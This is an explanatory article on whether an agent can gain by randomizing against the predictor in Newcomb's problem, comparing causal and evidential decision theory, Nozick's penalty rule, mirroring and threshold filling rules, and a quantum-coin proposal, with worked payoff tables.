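# Randomizing against the predictor in Newcomb's problem

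## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does it mean to randomize in it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing.

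The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. Opinion was still divided in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box. Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him.

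When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented Newcomb's problem to a class in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student asked why one couldn't get out of it by flipping a coin. The answer depends on what the predictor does when someone decides by coin flip, which the usual version of the problem doesn't specify.

### The set-up and the two standard answers

The order of events matters. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a version in which the participant first spends time in an examination room, where the predictor may take measurements and look into the participant's history. The predictor then makes its prediction and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. After that, the participant sits down to decide, with pencil and paper and as much time as they like. They know all of this, including how often the predictor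 is right, but not what it predicted.

Write M for the $1,000,000 and K for the $1,000. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents, so q is the same for both acts:

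- value of one-boxing = qM
- value of two-boxing = qM + K

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever q is. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one act does better in every possible state of the world. Such arguments can go wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with an example. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Causal theorists hold that the argument for two-boxing contains no such mistake, because taking a box does not change the chance that there is money in it.

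Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Learning that one has taken only the opaque box is then very good news about its contents:

- value of one-boxing = R × M
- value of two-boxing = (1 − R) × M + K

If the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy R exceeds (M + K)/2M, which is 0.5005, so the two theories recommend different choices even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

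Aaronson's predictor has played thousands of times without an error. Nozick also thought near-certainty was essential, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. But Neal expects that many people would still take one box at 60%, and he points out that much of the literature uses 90%.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that this is an odd case in which irrational people get the prizes. Neal thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistics about people like the agent, he would take both boxes. If it simulates the agent's thoughts in full, he would take one box, because the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes that box to be full or empty.

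### Letting chance decide

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the options instead of picking one. With two options, it can be described by a single number p, the probability of one-boxing. At p = 1 the agent takes one box, at p = 0 it takes both, and at p = 1/2 it tosses a fair coin to decide. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the agent an idealized device for randomizing, a free coin with whatever bias the agent likes. The agent can then choose any probability distribution over the acts, instead of choosing only among the acts themselves.

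The effect of randomizing on Newcomb's problem depends on how much the predictor knows. If it can foresee how the coin will land, tossing the coin is just an indirect way of choosing an act that the predictor has already foreseen. Neal notes that a predictor that simulated a participant's thoughts would also have to simulate the surroundings, perhaps including any coins being tossed. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) consider most versions of the problem to be of this kind, in that the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent has no way of randomizing that would evade it.

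Alternatively, the predictor might know only p, and not how the coin lands. Its chance of guessing the act correctly is then at most the larger of p and 1 − p, which is one half for a fair coin. Bell and colleagues adopt this version because they find it more realistic for AI systems. Someone who has a program's source code may be able to work out how likely each action is without being able to tell which one the program will take. If the code is too complex to yield exact probabilities, they can be estimated by running the program many times and counting how often it takes each action.

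A predictor that runs a copy of the agent learns the outcome of the agent's coin toss if the copy's coin always lands the same way. If the two coins are independent, the predictor has only drawn one sample from the agent's probabilities. This difference can change the best plan. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a game in which the agent may take either of two boxes or neither. The best plan is to randomize between the boxes if the agent and the copy can toss independently, and to take neither box if they can't.

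Or the predictor might know neither the outcome nor p. Neal imagines one that sorts people into categories, say those with a college education and high blood pressure, and looks up what most others in the category did. It never learns the probability a particular person chose in the deliberation room, although people in the same category may tend to choose similar ones.

If the predictor knows p but not the act, its accuracy R can differ between the two acts for a participant who knows her own p. In an example of Neal's, half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee anyone's draw, so it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone else. It is right 80% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so to an outside observer it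 looks like an ordinary Newcomb predictor. But a participant who has just settled on 0.8 can deduce that the predictor expected one-boxing and that the million is in the box. The prediction is then certainly right if she takes one box and certainly wrong if she takes two. Before the draw, it still has an 80% chance of being right, but the EDT sums above need the same R for each act, and for her R is no longer the same.

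Wolpert and Benford prove a more general result of this kind. If the predictor is right at some fixed rate above one half whichever act the agent performs, and the act is statistically independent of the prediction, then p must be 0 or 1, so the agent isn't randomizing. They think this dissolves the paradox, because one-boxers assume the fixed rate and two-boxers assume the independence, so the two camps are playing different games. Neal disagrees. He says that a game in which the prediction is independent of the choice leaves out the predictor's skill, which was the point of the story, and that two-boxers need only causal independence anyway. His objection to the dissolution seems right, but it doesn't undermine the proof. No version of the problem can combine that fixed accuracy for each act with an agent who chooses by a coin toss independent of the prediction.

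### Where the chance comes from

How much a predictor can know depends partly on the source of the randomness. The obvious choice is a physical process whose outcome nobody can compute in advance, such as a coin toss. This is the best candidate for what the following sections call private randomness, a source of chance whose outcomes the predictor can neither foresee nor copy.

A pseudorandom program starts from a number called the seed and does fixed arithmetic on it to produce a string of digits with no visible pattern. Anyone who has the program and the seed can produce the same string, so the output is as good as a coin flip only against a predictor that lacks the seed.

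People can also randomize in their heads. Neal suggests taking one box if the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number, which hardly anyone knows without doing the sum. Aaronson suggests counting the letters in the name of one's first-grade teacher. Neither procedure involves physical chance, since the answer is already fixed and the agent just hasn't worked it out. A predictor with the phone number could easily add the digits, but it would be hard to know that this agent would use a phone number and not a teacher's name. Aaronson concludes that the predictor would have to know absolutely everything about the agent, to the point of running a simulation that amounts to a second copy.

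Trying to be random without a procedure works much less well. Aaronson wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, largely because people switch back and forth too often. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, even though he knew exactly how it worked. One student, who said he had just used his free will, held it to 50%.

### Why mixing normally gains nothing

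In an ordinary decision none of this would be worth the trouble. Icard begins with a driver coming up to a stop sign at what looks like an empty intersection, who can stop, or drive through and risk a fine. Suppose that, all things considered, stopping is worth 5 on some scale and driving through is worth 7. Then tossing a fair coin between them is worth 6. If two acts are worth V₁ and V₂, a plan that performs the first with probability p is worth

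pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂,

which is a weighted average of the two and so can't be larger than the better one. When the acts are exactly tied the coin does no harm, but it does no good either. Icard gives the general condition: for randomizing to be strictly better than every plain act, a mixture must be able to be worth more than the average of its parts, and ordinary expected utility, with one set of probabilities over the states of the world, never allows that.

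The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, as long as randomizing doesn't change the value of either act. Under EDT, if the predictor foresees the outcome of the toss with 90% accuracy, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Tossing a fair coin is worth the average, $500,500, which is far less than taking one box. Under CDT, tossing the coin is worth $500 less in expectation than taking both.

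But the argument assumes, as Icard says explicitly, that an act is worth the same whether the agent picked it outright or the device did. This means that the relevant state of the world must not depend on how the agent selected the act. His counterexample is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your probabilities before moving. If you are certain to play any one of the three, you lose, but if you play each with equal probability, you win a third of the time. The mixture does better than the average of three certain losses because the opponent's move changes with your probabilities.

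Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is tested by picking at random each day between a careful style and an aggressive one. If other drivers don't know the day's style, careful driving will probably look good. But if a whole fleet is then put on the road and everybody knows it drives carefully, other drivers start cutting in, and journeys take longer than the trial suggested. The reward for driving carefully on a given day therefore depends both on that act and on the car's policy, meaning the plan it follows from the start, including the probability of each style. Standard models in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) assume that the reward for an act doesn't depend on the policy, and in them some policy without randomness is always among the best. When the reward does depend on the policy, there are problems in which every best policy randomizes.

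A predictor that knows p can make Newcomb's problem work in the same way. Let f(p), the filling rule, be the chance that the opaque box is full when the agent one-boxes with probability p, and suppose the predictor can't foresee the toss. The agent takes the opaque box either way, and adds the transparent one with probability 1 − p, so the plan is worth

f(p) × M + (1 − p) × K.

If f is the same for every p, this is a straight line, highest at p = 0, and the averaging argument holds. If f varies with p, the value of a mixture can be far from the average of the values at the two ends. f varies under Nozick's stipulation that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomize, but it can also vary less drastically. Raising p by one percentage point gives up $10 of expected money from the transparent box, but it increases the total expected payoff if it raises the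 probability that the opaque box is full by more than one in 100,000.

CDT and EDT differ on whether the agent may count that gain. If the agent fixes p before the predictor looks, that choice helps to cause what goes into the box. If the agent chooses p when already sitting in front of the boxes, the choice can't affect their contents, though it may still be excellent evidence of what the predictor did. Icard distinguishes these two kinds of dependence. In the second case, CDT treats the chance of a full box as a constant that p can't change, so the averaging argument applies again and the best p is zero.

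## Why did Nozick say that a randomizer finds the box empty?

Nozick addressed randomizing in one sentence, the first endnote of his 1969 paper. He stipulated that if the predictor expects the player to "consciously randomize" the choice, it does not put the million in the opaque box. His two examples were flipping a coin and deciding to do one act if the next object the player happens to see is blue and the other act if it isn't. We will call this stipulation the penalty rule.

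The penalty applies only if the predictor foresees that the player will randomize, so a player who tosses a coin on an unforeseen whim escapes it. The predictor doesn't need to know how the coin will land. The coin's bias doesn't matter either. A player with a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking both boxes finds the box empty, just as a player with a fair coin does, even when she ends up taking only that box. If the predictor foresees that she will randomize, she can get at most $1,000.

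Nozick later moved the rule from the notes into the statement of the problem itself, in a long commentary on readers' letters that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his *Scientific American* column of March 1974. The rule appears there in brackets, and its wording is slightly broader. The box stays empty if the predictor expects you to "base your choice on some random event". Nozick dropped the word "consciously" and the two examples. He then added that you know these facts and that the predictor knows you know them, so anyone thinking of tossing a coin knows that the box will be empty if the predictor expects it.

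The readers were answering an earlier column, from July 1973. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a French chapter that retells that column, includes the same rule for people who toss a coin instead of choosing. This is some evidence that Gardner printed the rule in 1973 too, but the chapter also draws on the 1974 column, so the rule could have come from there. It is also unclear who came up with the penalty. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online encyclopedia entry, credits Newcomb. That may well be right, since Nozick had discussed the problem with him, but the endnote doesn't mention Newcomb.

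### The record that coins would spoil

Nozick didn't explain the rule in the endnote, but the reason is fairly obvious. Suppose every player tosses a fair coin after the predictor has filled the boxes, and the predictor can't foresee the toss. Whatever it predicts, it has an even chance of being wrong, so over many players it will be right about half the time. But the predictor is supposed to have an excellent record. In Arbital's version it has been right in all 67 previous games. If all 67 players had tossed fair coins, the chance of that record would be 1 in 2⁶⁷, or roughly one in 150 billion billion.

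It doesn't take a whole population of coin-tossers to cause trouble. If a share r of the players toss fair coins, and the predictor is right about everyone else, its overall accuracy is

1 − r/2.

If a predictor is right 99% of the time, at most 2% of the people it faces can be coin-tossers, and if it is right 90% of the time, at most 20% can be.

The penalty rule protects the predictor's record mainly by deterrence. Players who want the million and know the rule won't toss a coin, so r stays small. The rule also gives the predictor a third forecast, "this one will randomize", which can be correct about the few who toss anyway. This helps only partly, because an observer who sees only the boxes and the choices will sometimes see a coin-tosser take one box and find it empty, and will count that as a mistake.

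In one online discussion, a participant with a background in computer science argued that Newcomb's problem contradicts itself without such a rule. No predictor can do better than 50% against a fair coin, but the problem requires one that does, so its conditions can't be met. If the predictor can foresee the coin, the participant went on, the decision is settled before the player sits down, and it seems mistaken to ask what she should choose. Another participant agreed that it would be absurd to combine perfect prediction with a source of chance the predictor can't foresee, but thought this was a gap in the wording that one more clause would fix. The clause could impose a penalty like Nozick's, or pay the player in proportion to her probability of one-boxing.

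The second participant seems to have the stronger argument. There is a contradiction only if the predictor is nearly always right, the players have coins whose tosses it can't foresee, and many of them use those coins. Newcomb's problem includes only the first assumption. The predictor could keep its record even if the players had such coins, as long as hardly anybody had tossed one.

The same argument arose in the comments on *Cheating Omega*, a forum post that proposes using a quantum coin to beat the predictor, which is often called Omega. Some commenters replied that Omega is right by definition, so it has foreseen the result of any device the player uses. The poster answered that quantum random number generators exist and omniscient predictors don't, so a decision theory for the real world has to handle such generators. Another commenter cited the endnote and pointed out that Nozick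 had already considered this. The poster also mentioned a milder alternative, in which Omega never offers the game to people it can't predict. This would protect Omega's record as well as the penalty does, because people who toss coins would never play.

According to the post, if Omega does let them play, its record will get worse, and the next player can't tell whether Omega has become a worse predictor or the earlier players were just harder to predict.

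Other people had called the problem incoherent long before this. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 13 held that its conditions were impossible or inconsistent, by Nozick's count in Gardner's column. The reasons he reported concern physics and free will, and none involves a coin. The closest is a physicist's objection that the predictor would need information travelling faster than light to foresee every light signal that reaches the player's eyes before she chooses. A player who chooses by the colour of the next object she sees is relying on those signals. Under the penalty rule, the predictor has to foresee only that she will decide in this way, not the colour of the object.

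### Is the penalty arbitrary?

Neal considers the penalty an unmotivated restriction on how people may choose. He says everyone would find it odd if the predictor withheld the million from players who used logarithms at any point in their reasoning. He finds it just as odd to forbid randomizing, which is a common strategy in games.

The obvious reply is that a predictor can be as accurate about people who use logarithms as about anyone else, but can be right only half the time about people who toss a fair coin it can't foresee. That is a reason to penalize coins but not logarithms. How strong a reason it is depends on how accurate the predictor must be. Nozick wanted near-certainty, which allows very few coin-tossers. Neal accepts much less. If the predictor has to be right only 60% of the time, then by the formula above up to 80% of the players could toss fair coins, provided it got everyone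 else right, so a ban does look excessive for such a predictor.

Arbital objects to the penalty for a different reason, that it "violates algorithm-independence". The entry doesn't explain the phrase, but it presumably means that a player's winnings should depend on what she chooses and not on how she chose it. Under the penalty rule, a player who takes one box after thinking it over gets the million, while a player who takes one box because a coin came up heads gets nothing. Without a requirement like algorithm-independence, one could make any theory of rational choice look bad by inventing a predictor that penalizes its followers. Arbital therefore drops the rule and supposes that the predictor can foresee coin flips.

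This gives the two one-boxers the same amount, but it does so by making the predictor stronger. Arbital suggests that one could predict people's choices from something like a brain scan, but a scan won't reveal how a coin will land ten minutes later. If the coin toss is unforeseeable, no rule can satisfy the requirement, because the predictor has to fill the box or leave it empty before the toss and so can't give heads a full box and tails an empty one. It must base its decision about a coin-tosser on something other than the act she ends up performing. That is a decent defence of having some special rule for randomizers, but it doesn't favour Nozick's rule over milder ones.

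### What a player knows about her own probability

Neal rejects the ban but accepts that unforeseeable coins damage the problem, and he identifies where. Two of his conditions for a proper Newcomb problem concern the predictor's accuracy. Condition (i), the statistical one, requires that to an outside observer the predictor has the same probability R of being right about people who take one box and people who take both. Condition (k) requires that nothing the player knows while deliberating moves her own probability that the prediction is right, given either act, away from R.

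His example of a population in which half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2 satisfies the first condition and not the second. With 1,000 players, and every draw coming out exactly as expected, the numbers are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 players with p = 0.8 | 400 | 100 | one-boxing |
| 500 players with p = 0.2 | 100 | 400 | two-boxing |

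The predictor was correct for 400 of the 500 people who take one box and for 400 of the 500 who take both. R is 0.8 for each act, so condition (i) holds.

Condition (k) fails because a player who has settled on p = 0.8 can deduce the prediction. For her, the probability that the prediction is right is 1 given one act and 0 given the other, but the condition requires 0.8 for both. This failure is serious because the usual case for one-boxing depends on the player being unable to tell what the predictor did until she considers her own act. This player already knows that the million is there, just as she would if both boxes were transparent, and Neal reports that supporters of both theories widely accept two-boxing in the transparent version.

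He suggests a weaker condition, (k′), which drops the words "given either act". It requires only that nothing the player knows changes her overall probability that the prediction will be right. The player with p = 0.8 meets this condition, since her overall probability is still 0.8.

The weaker condition still excludes most randomizing. A prediction's chance of being right can't exceed the probability of the player's more likely act, so a player who chose p = 0.5 in this population would know that the prediction had only an even chance of being right, and (k′) would fail for her. With R at 0.8, it fails for every p between 0.2 and 0.8, and with R at 0.99, for every p between 0.01 and 0.99. So the repair is useful for the moderately accurate predictors Neal is interested in, but with a predictor as good as Nozick's it still excludes almost all randomizing.

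The penalty rule makes people who randomize rare, but it doesn't restore condition (k) for them, since they can infer that their box is probably empty. Neal thinks they would be rare even without the rule, because the usual arguments lead people to prefer taking one box or taking two, and someone who ends up indifferent can just pick without using an explicit random method. At worst, he says, most discussions of the problem can leave out the occasional person who insists on randomizing. The endnote therefore seems unnecessary for ordinary purposes, though it would be needed if players could gain by randomizing.

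### Who counts as a randomizer?

Nozick's two examples are easy cases. A harder one is Neal's player who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The endnote probably covers her, because she deliberately ties her choice to a fact she doesn't know, much like the player who waits to see a blue object. The 1974 wording probably doesn't, because the sum of a phone number's digits is hardly a random event.

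If the rule is meant to protect the predictor's record, neither wording is quite right. The predictor has no need to penalize her if it can foresee the result of her sum, since it can then predict her act like anyone else's. Otherwise, it will do no better with her than with a coin-tosser. Someone who never consciously randomizes, but dithers and finally grabs whatever is nearest, may be just as hard to predict. A population of such people would spoil the record just as much, yet the endnote doesn't apply to them.

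We could instead define a randomizer, whatever her method, as anyone whose probability p of one-boxing is strictly between 0 and 1, but then we have to say whose probability p is. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* imagined a player wondering whether to one-box with probability 0.8 or 0.9. If she is equally likely to settle on either, her overall chance of one-boxing is 0.85, and the commenter doubted that she could choose p in any meaningful sense. Another commenter answered that p is the probability Omega assigns, given nearly everything about her brain and her surroundings but nothing about the hidden source of chance. That seems the right way to read p here. But if Omega examines people early and can't yet tell which way they will go, an undecided player has an intermediate p even if she never tosses a coin. A penalty on every intermediate p would then punish her for not having made up her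 mind.

A strict rule of this kind would also leave the box empty for players who don't randomize. One commenter proposed that Omega leave the box empty unless the player one-boxes with probability 1. Somebody objected that nobody would ever get the million, since there is always some chance of dying before the decision. A further reply added that even a player who could read her own source code couldn't rule out an outside force altering her choice, and that the best response to such a rule is to take both boxes.

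Counting only players who live to choose would deal with the deaths, but slips are harder to handle. A person firmly resolved to take one box may still misunderstand the instructions or pick up the wrong thing. If the chance of this is one in a million, her p is 0.999999, and a literal requirement that p = 1 would treat her like someone who tosses a coin. Everybody has some chance of slipping, so the opaque box would be empty for everybody. Taking it alone would then yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000, so the two decision theories would both recommend taking both.

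The commenter who had asked for certainty lowered the requirement to "greater than 99.95%". This turns the penalty into a threshold rule, under which the predictor fills the box if p is above a fixed value. The figure is arbitrary, and any figure below 1 allows a little deliberate randomizing. A player could carry a device that tells her to take both boxes once in 10,000 times. Her p would be 0.9999, the same as that of a committed one-boxer who slips equally often, and a predictor that knows only p would have to fill the box for both. Nozick's word "consciously" separates the two players, since only the first randomizes on purpose. But to apply it, the predictor must know how each player arrives at her choice as well as how likely the choice is. The payoff then depends on the player's method, which is what Arbital objected to.

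## How much can randomizing earn under each rule the predictor might follow?

The penalty rule and the threshold rule are two of several ways a predictor could treat a player who leaves the choice to chance. To compare them, suppose again that the predictor knows p but can't foresee the toss. With a filling rule f(p), the expected payoff is then

u(p) = M f(p) + K(1 − p).

Given p, whether the opaque box is full is independent of the agent's random draw, so an agent who draws "take both boxes" can still find the opaque box full and receive $1,001,000.

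If the predictor foresees the outcome of the toss, that can't happen. The box is then full exactly when the agent ends up taking it alone. The agent gets M with probability p and K otherwise, for an expected payoff of

pM + (1 − p)K.

The table gives the payoffs under five rules. An agent with p = 0.75 might toss two fair coins and take both boxes only if both land tails.

| Rule | When the opaque box is full | p = 1 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
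|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome foreseen | when the agent will in fact take one box | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Mirroring | with probability p | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Threshold at one half | when p is above 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Threshold at 0.9995 | when p is above 0.9995 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Penalty | when p = 1 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |

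Of the mixtures in the table, only p = 0.75 with the threshold at one half earns more than the $1,000,000 a sure one-boxer gets. A fair coin would earn even more, $1,000,500, if the predictor also filled the box at exactly one half.

The last two rows look identical because the rules differ only for agents who randomize but take both boxes less than once in 2,000 times. With a threshold at 0.9995, these agents still get the million and gain up to 50 cents on average. Under the penalty rule they earn the least, since someone who takes both boxes once in a million times finds the opaque box empty and earns a tenth of a cent on average. Every mixture earns less than $1,000 under this rule, so randomizing is worse than always taking one box or always taking both.

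### Mirroring

Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from November 2005, used the mirroring rule to argue that a coin flip doesn't get anyone out of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expects you to take one box with probability p, it puts the million in with the same probability. Three of the four possible cases pay something, and Aaronson added them up:

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

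One reader asked whether a coin would still defeat the predictor, since nobody could foresee the toss with complete accuracy. Aaronson agreed that nobody could, but said the predictor doesn't need to. The payoff is highest at p = 1, so the best plan is still to take one box. He gave a similar answer to readers who brought up quantum mechanics, saying that the predictor needs only the probabilities of your choices, which quantum randomness doesn't hide. But he conceded that the predictor might be unable to learn your brain's state without violating the no-cloning theorem, which says that an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

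The right-hand side of Aaronson's equation is also the payoff against a predictor that foresees the outcome. The agent always takes the opaque box, so the average payoff depends only on how often that box is full and how often the agent adds the transparent one, not on whether the box is full when the agent takes it alone. Under both rules, the box is full with probability p.

The individual results do depend on it. With a fair coin, an agent facing a mirroring predictor is equally likely to get $1,000,000, $1,001,000, $1,000 or nothing. If the predictor foresees the toss, the agent gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Both work out at $500,500 on average, but the predictors' records are very different. The one that foresees the toss is always right, while a mirroring predictor is right with probability

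p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 62.5% at p = 0.75 and only 50% for a fair coin. Neal, who cites the mirroring rule from a later work of Aaronson's, published in 2013, also notes that its accuracy can fall to one half.

So a predictor that cares about its record has a reason not to mirror. Against an agent with p = 0.75, it could predict one-boxing every time and be right 75% of the time. Neal mentions another way to score predictions if p could be observed, which counts a prediction of one-boxing as correct if p is at least one half and a prediction of two-boxing as correct if p is at most one half. By this standard, a predictor with a threshold at one half is never wrong, while a mirroring predictor facing p = 0.75 is wrong a quarter of the time.

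Aaronson's argument therefore works if the predictor mirrors, but the problem doesn't require it to. He wrote that the predictor "can make" the payoff come out this way. The most natural way for the predictor to mirror is to run one copy of the agent, with its own independent coin, and fill the box if the copy takes one box. This would explain why a predictor might mirror even though guessing the likelier act would be more accurate, since one run doesn't reveal which act is likelier.

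Bell and colleagues build mirroring into their formal version of Newcomb's problem, with a prize of 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one. Under any given policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take one box.

### Mirroring with mistakes

A less skilful predictor might mirror imperfectly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the rule

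f(p) = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α),

where α is the predictor's accuracy about agents who don't randomize. At α = 1 this is plain mirroring, and at α = 0.5 the predictor guesses at random and ignores p. The 75% accurate predictor described in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* is a case in between. It tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent. If it does, it follows the simulation, and otherwise it fills the box at random. The box is then full with probability 0.75 for a sure one-boxer and 0.25 for a sure two-boxer, and the two plans are worth $750,000 and $251,000.

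Aryal and colleagues put 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, so the payoff is

10[(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

The expected payoff increases with p, the probability of one-boxing, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and decreases if α is below it. The best policy therefore switches directly from always two-boxing to always one-boxing as the predictor improves. At exactly 0.55, every p has an expected payoff of 5.5. Over 1,000 rounds, a program that picks the candidate p with the best worst-case value chose the best policy and earned what the formula predicts. The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this checks its calculations but doesn't test whether it could have learned to take one box.

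The switch comes at α = (M + K)/(2M), which is 0.5005 for the usual M = $1,000,000 and K = $1,000. EDT switches between one-boxing and two-boxing at the same accuracy in the standard problem.

Randomizing never does strictly better than both one-boxing and two-boxing under any of these rules, because f is a straight line. Adding K(1 − p) gives another straight line, which is highest at one end unless it is flat. The predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, but a mixture is worth exactly the weighted average of one-boxing and two-boxing. Randomizing can do strictly better only if f has a bend or a jump.

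### Two coins against Omega

*Cheating Omega* relies on a jump. The agent commits to tossing two quantum coins after Omega makes its offer, and to taking both boxes only if both land tails. Omega can't foresee the tosses, so its best guess is one-boxing, which has a 75% chance. The post compares this to drawing sweets from an urn with three purple sweets for every yellow one. The best forecast for four draws is four purples, even though one of the four will be yellow on average.

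If Omega goes by its best guess, the box is certainly full. Three of the four results of the coins pay $1,000,000 and the fourth pays $1,001,000, so the average is $1,000,250, which is $250 more than a sure one-boxer gets. The agent can gain more by taking both boxes more often, as long as one-boxing remains likelier. The gain approaches $500 as p falls towards one half but never reaches it, because at one half Omega no longer has a reason to predict one-boxing.

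The agent should also keep some distance from the threshold. If it can set its coin's bias only to within one percentage point, it should aim for p = 0.51, which is worth $1,000,490. Aiming lower could add at most $10 and would risk the million.

The post then makes Omega less reliable by having it reverse its prediction at random some of the time. These are the expected payoffs:

| How often Omega keeps its prediction | Take one box | Two quantum coins | Take both boxes |
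|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $990,250 | $11,000 |
| 50.1% | $501,000 | $501,250 | $500,000 |

Tossing the coins gains $250 in both rows, because Omega's random reversals affect a sure one-boxer and the agent who tosses two coins equally. The percentages describe Omega's accuracy about people who don't randomize. The "99% accurate" Omega predicts that agent correctly only 74.5% of the time.

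In the post's last case, Omega predicts by tossing a coin. The post values two-boxing at $500,500, which is $500 more than one-boxing, but an even chance of $1,001,000 or $1,000 is worth $501,000. The mistake matters because the post then notes that quantum coins also gain up to $500, whatever Omega's accuracy, and concludes that Newcomb's problem stops being "Newcomblike" for an agent with such coins. Two-boxing actually beats one-boxing by $1,000 against this Omega, twice the most the coins can gain. If Omega's accuracy about people who don't randomize is R, a coin just above the threshold is worth about RM + $500, and two-boxing is worth (1 − R)M + $1,000. Two-boxing is better if R is below 0.50025.

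The argument in *Cheating Omega* is correct for any more accurate Omega that predicts the likelier act, but it depends on that prediction rule. At p = 0.51, the agent expects $1,000,490 if Omega uses a threshold at one half, but only $510,490 if Omega mirrors the agent's probabilities.

When pressed by commenters, the poster distinguished two games. In Game A, the being making the offer knows the quantum state of the whole universe, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, so both results of each toss occur, in different branches. The being must fill the box or leave it empty before the branches split. To be right in as many branches as possible, weighted by probability, it should put the million in whenever p is above one half. The poster meant the claim about the best strategy to apply to this game.

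In Game B, the predictor is only better than chance, the agent has a randomizer the predictor can't foresee, and the setup doesn't require a view on many worlds. The poster considered this game more relevant to the real world. But its description doesn't specify f, because a predictor could beat chance by mirroring, or by looking up what similar people did without learning p. The $250 gain carries over to Game B only if the predictor can tell whether p is above or below one half and predicts accordingly.

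### The commenters' counter-rules

Several commenters on *Cheating Omega* proposed rules that would reduce or remove the gain from randomizing. One rule requires p to be above 0.9995, which leaves the agent at most 50 cents to gain.

Another was for Omega to take money out of the box in proportion to the probability of two-boxing. The box then always holds pM, so an agent who tosses a fair coin finds $500,000 in it. The poster accepted that the best reply would be to one-box with the highest possible probability, but objected that this was a different game, because Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty. However, a mirroring Omega obeys that restriction and pays the same on average, since a box that is full with probability p has an expected value of pM.

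Another comment proposed that Omega mirror the agent, putting the million in 75% of the time for someone who takes one box 75% of the time. The discussion also includes the incorrect claim that the best reply is then to take one box half the time, for an expected $250,000. Deciding by a fair coin earns an expected $500,500 against a mirroring Omega, and always taking one box earns $1,000,000. The $250,000 figure may come from p(1 − p)M, which peaks at that value when p is one half but counts only the cases where the box is full and the agent takes both.

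The most elaborate suggestion was for Omega to entangle the contents of the box with the agent's quantum coins, so that the box would hold the million if at least one coin landed heads and an equal mass of blank paper otherwise. This has the same effect as foreseeing the outcome, so the expected payoff of the two-coin plan falls to $750,250. The poster replied that the box would have to stay almost completely isolated from the outside world, and that if Omega can make the contents depend on later events, the game is no longer Newcomb's problem. The second point is fair, because the argument for two-boxing assumes that the contents are already fixed.

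### How large can the gain be?

The limits in this part are simple arithmetic from the payoff formula, not results from the literature. Compared with taking one box for sure, a plan with probability p gains

u(p) − u(1) = K(1 − p) − M[f(1) − f(p)].

The first term is the extra money from the transparent box, and the second is the cost of finding the opaque box empty more often. If sure one-boxers always get the million, f(1) = 1 and the second term can't add to the gain. The gain is therefore at most K(1 − p), which is $250 for two coins and $500 for one fair coin. It reaches this limit only if the opaque box is certain to be full.

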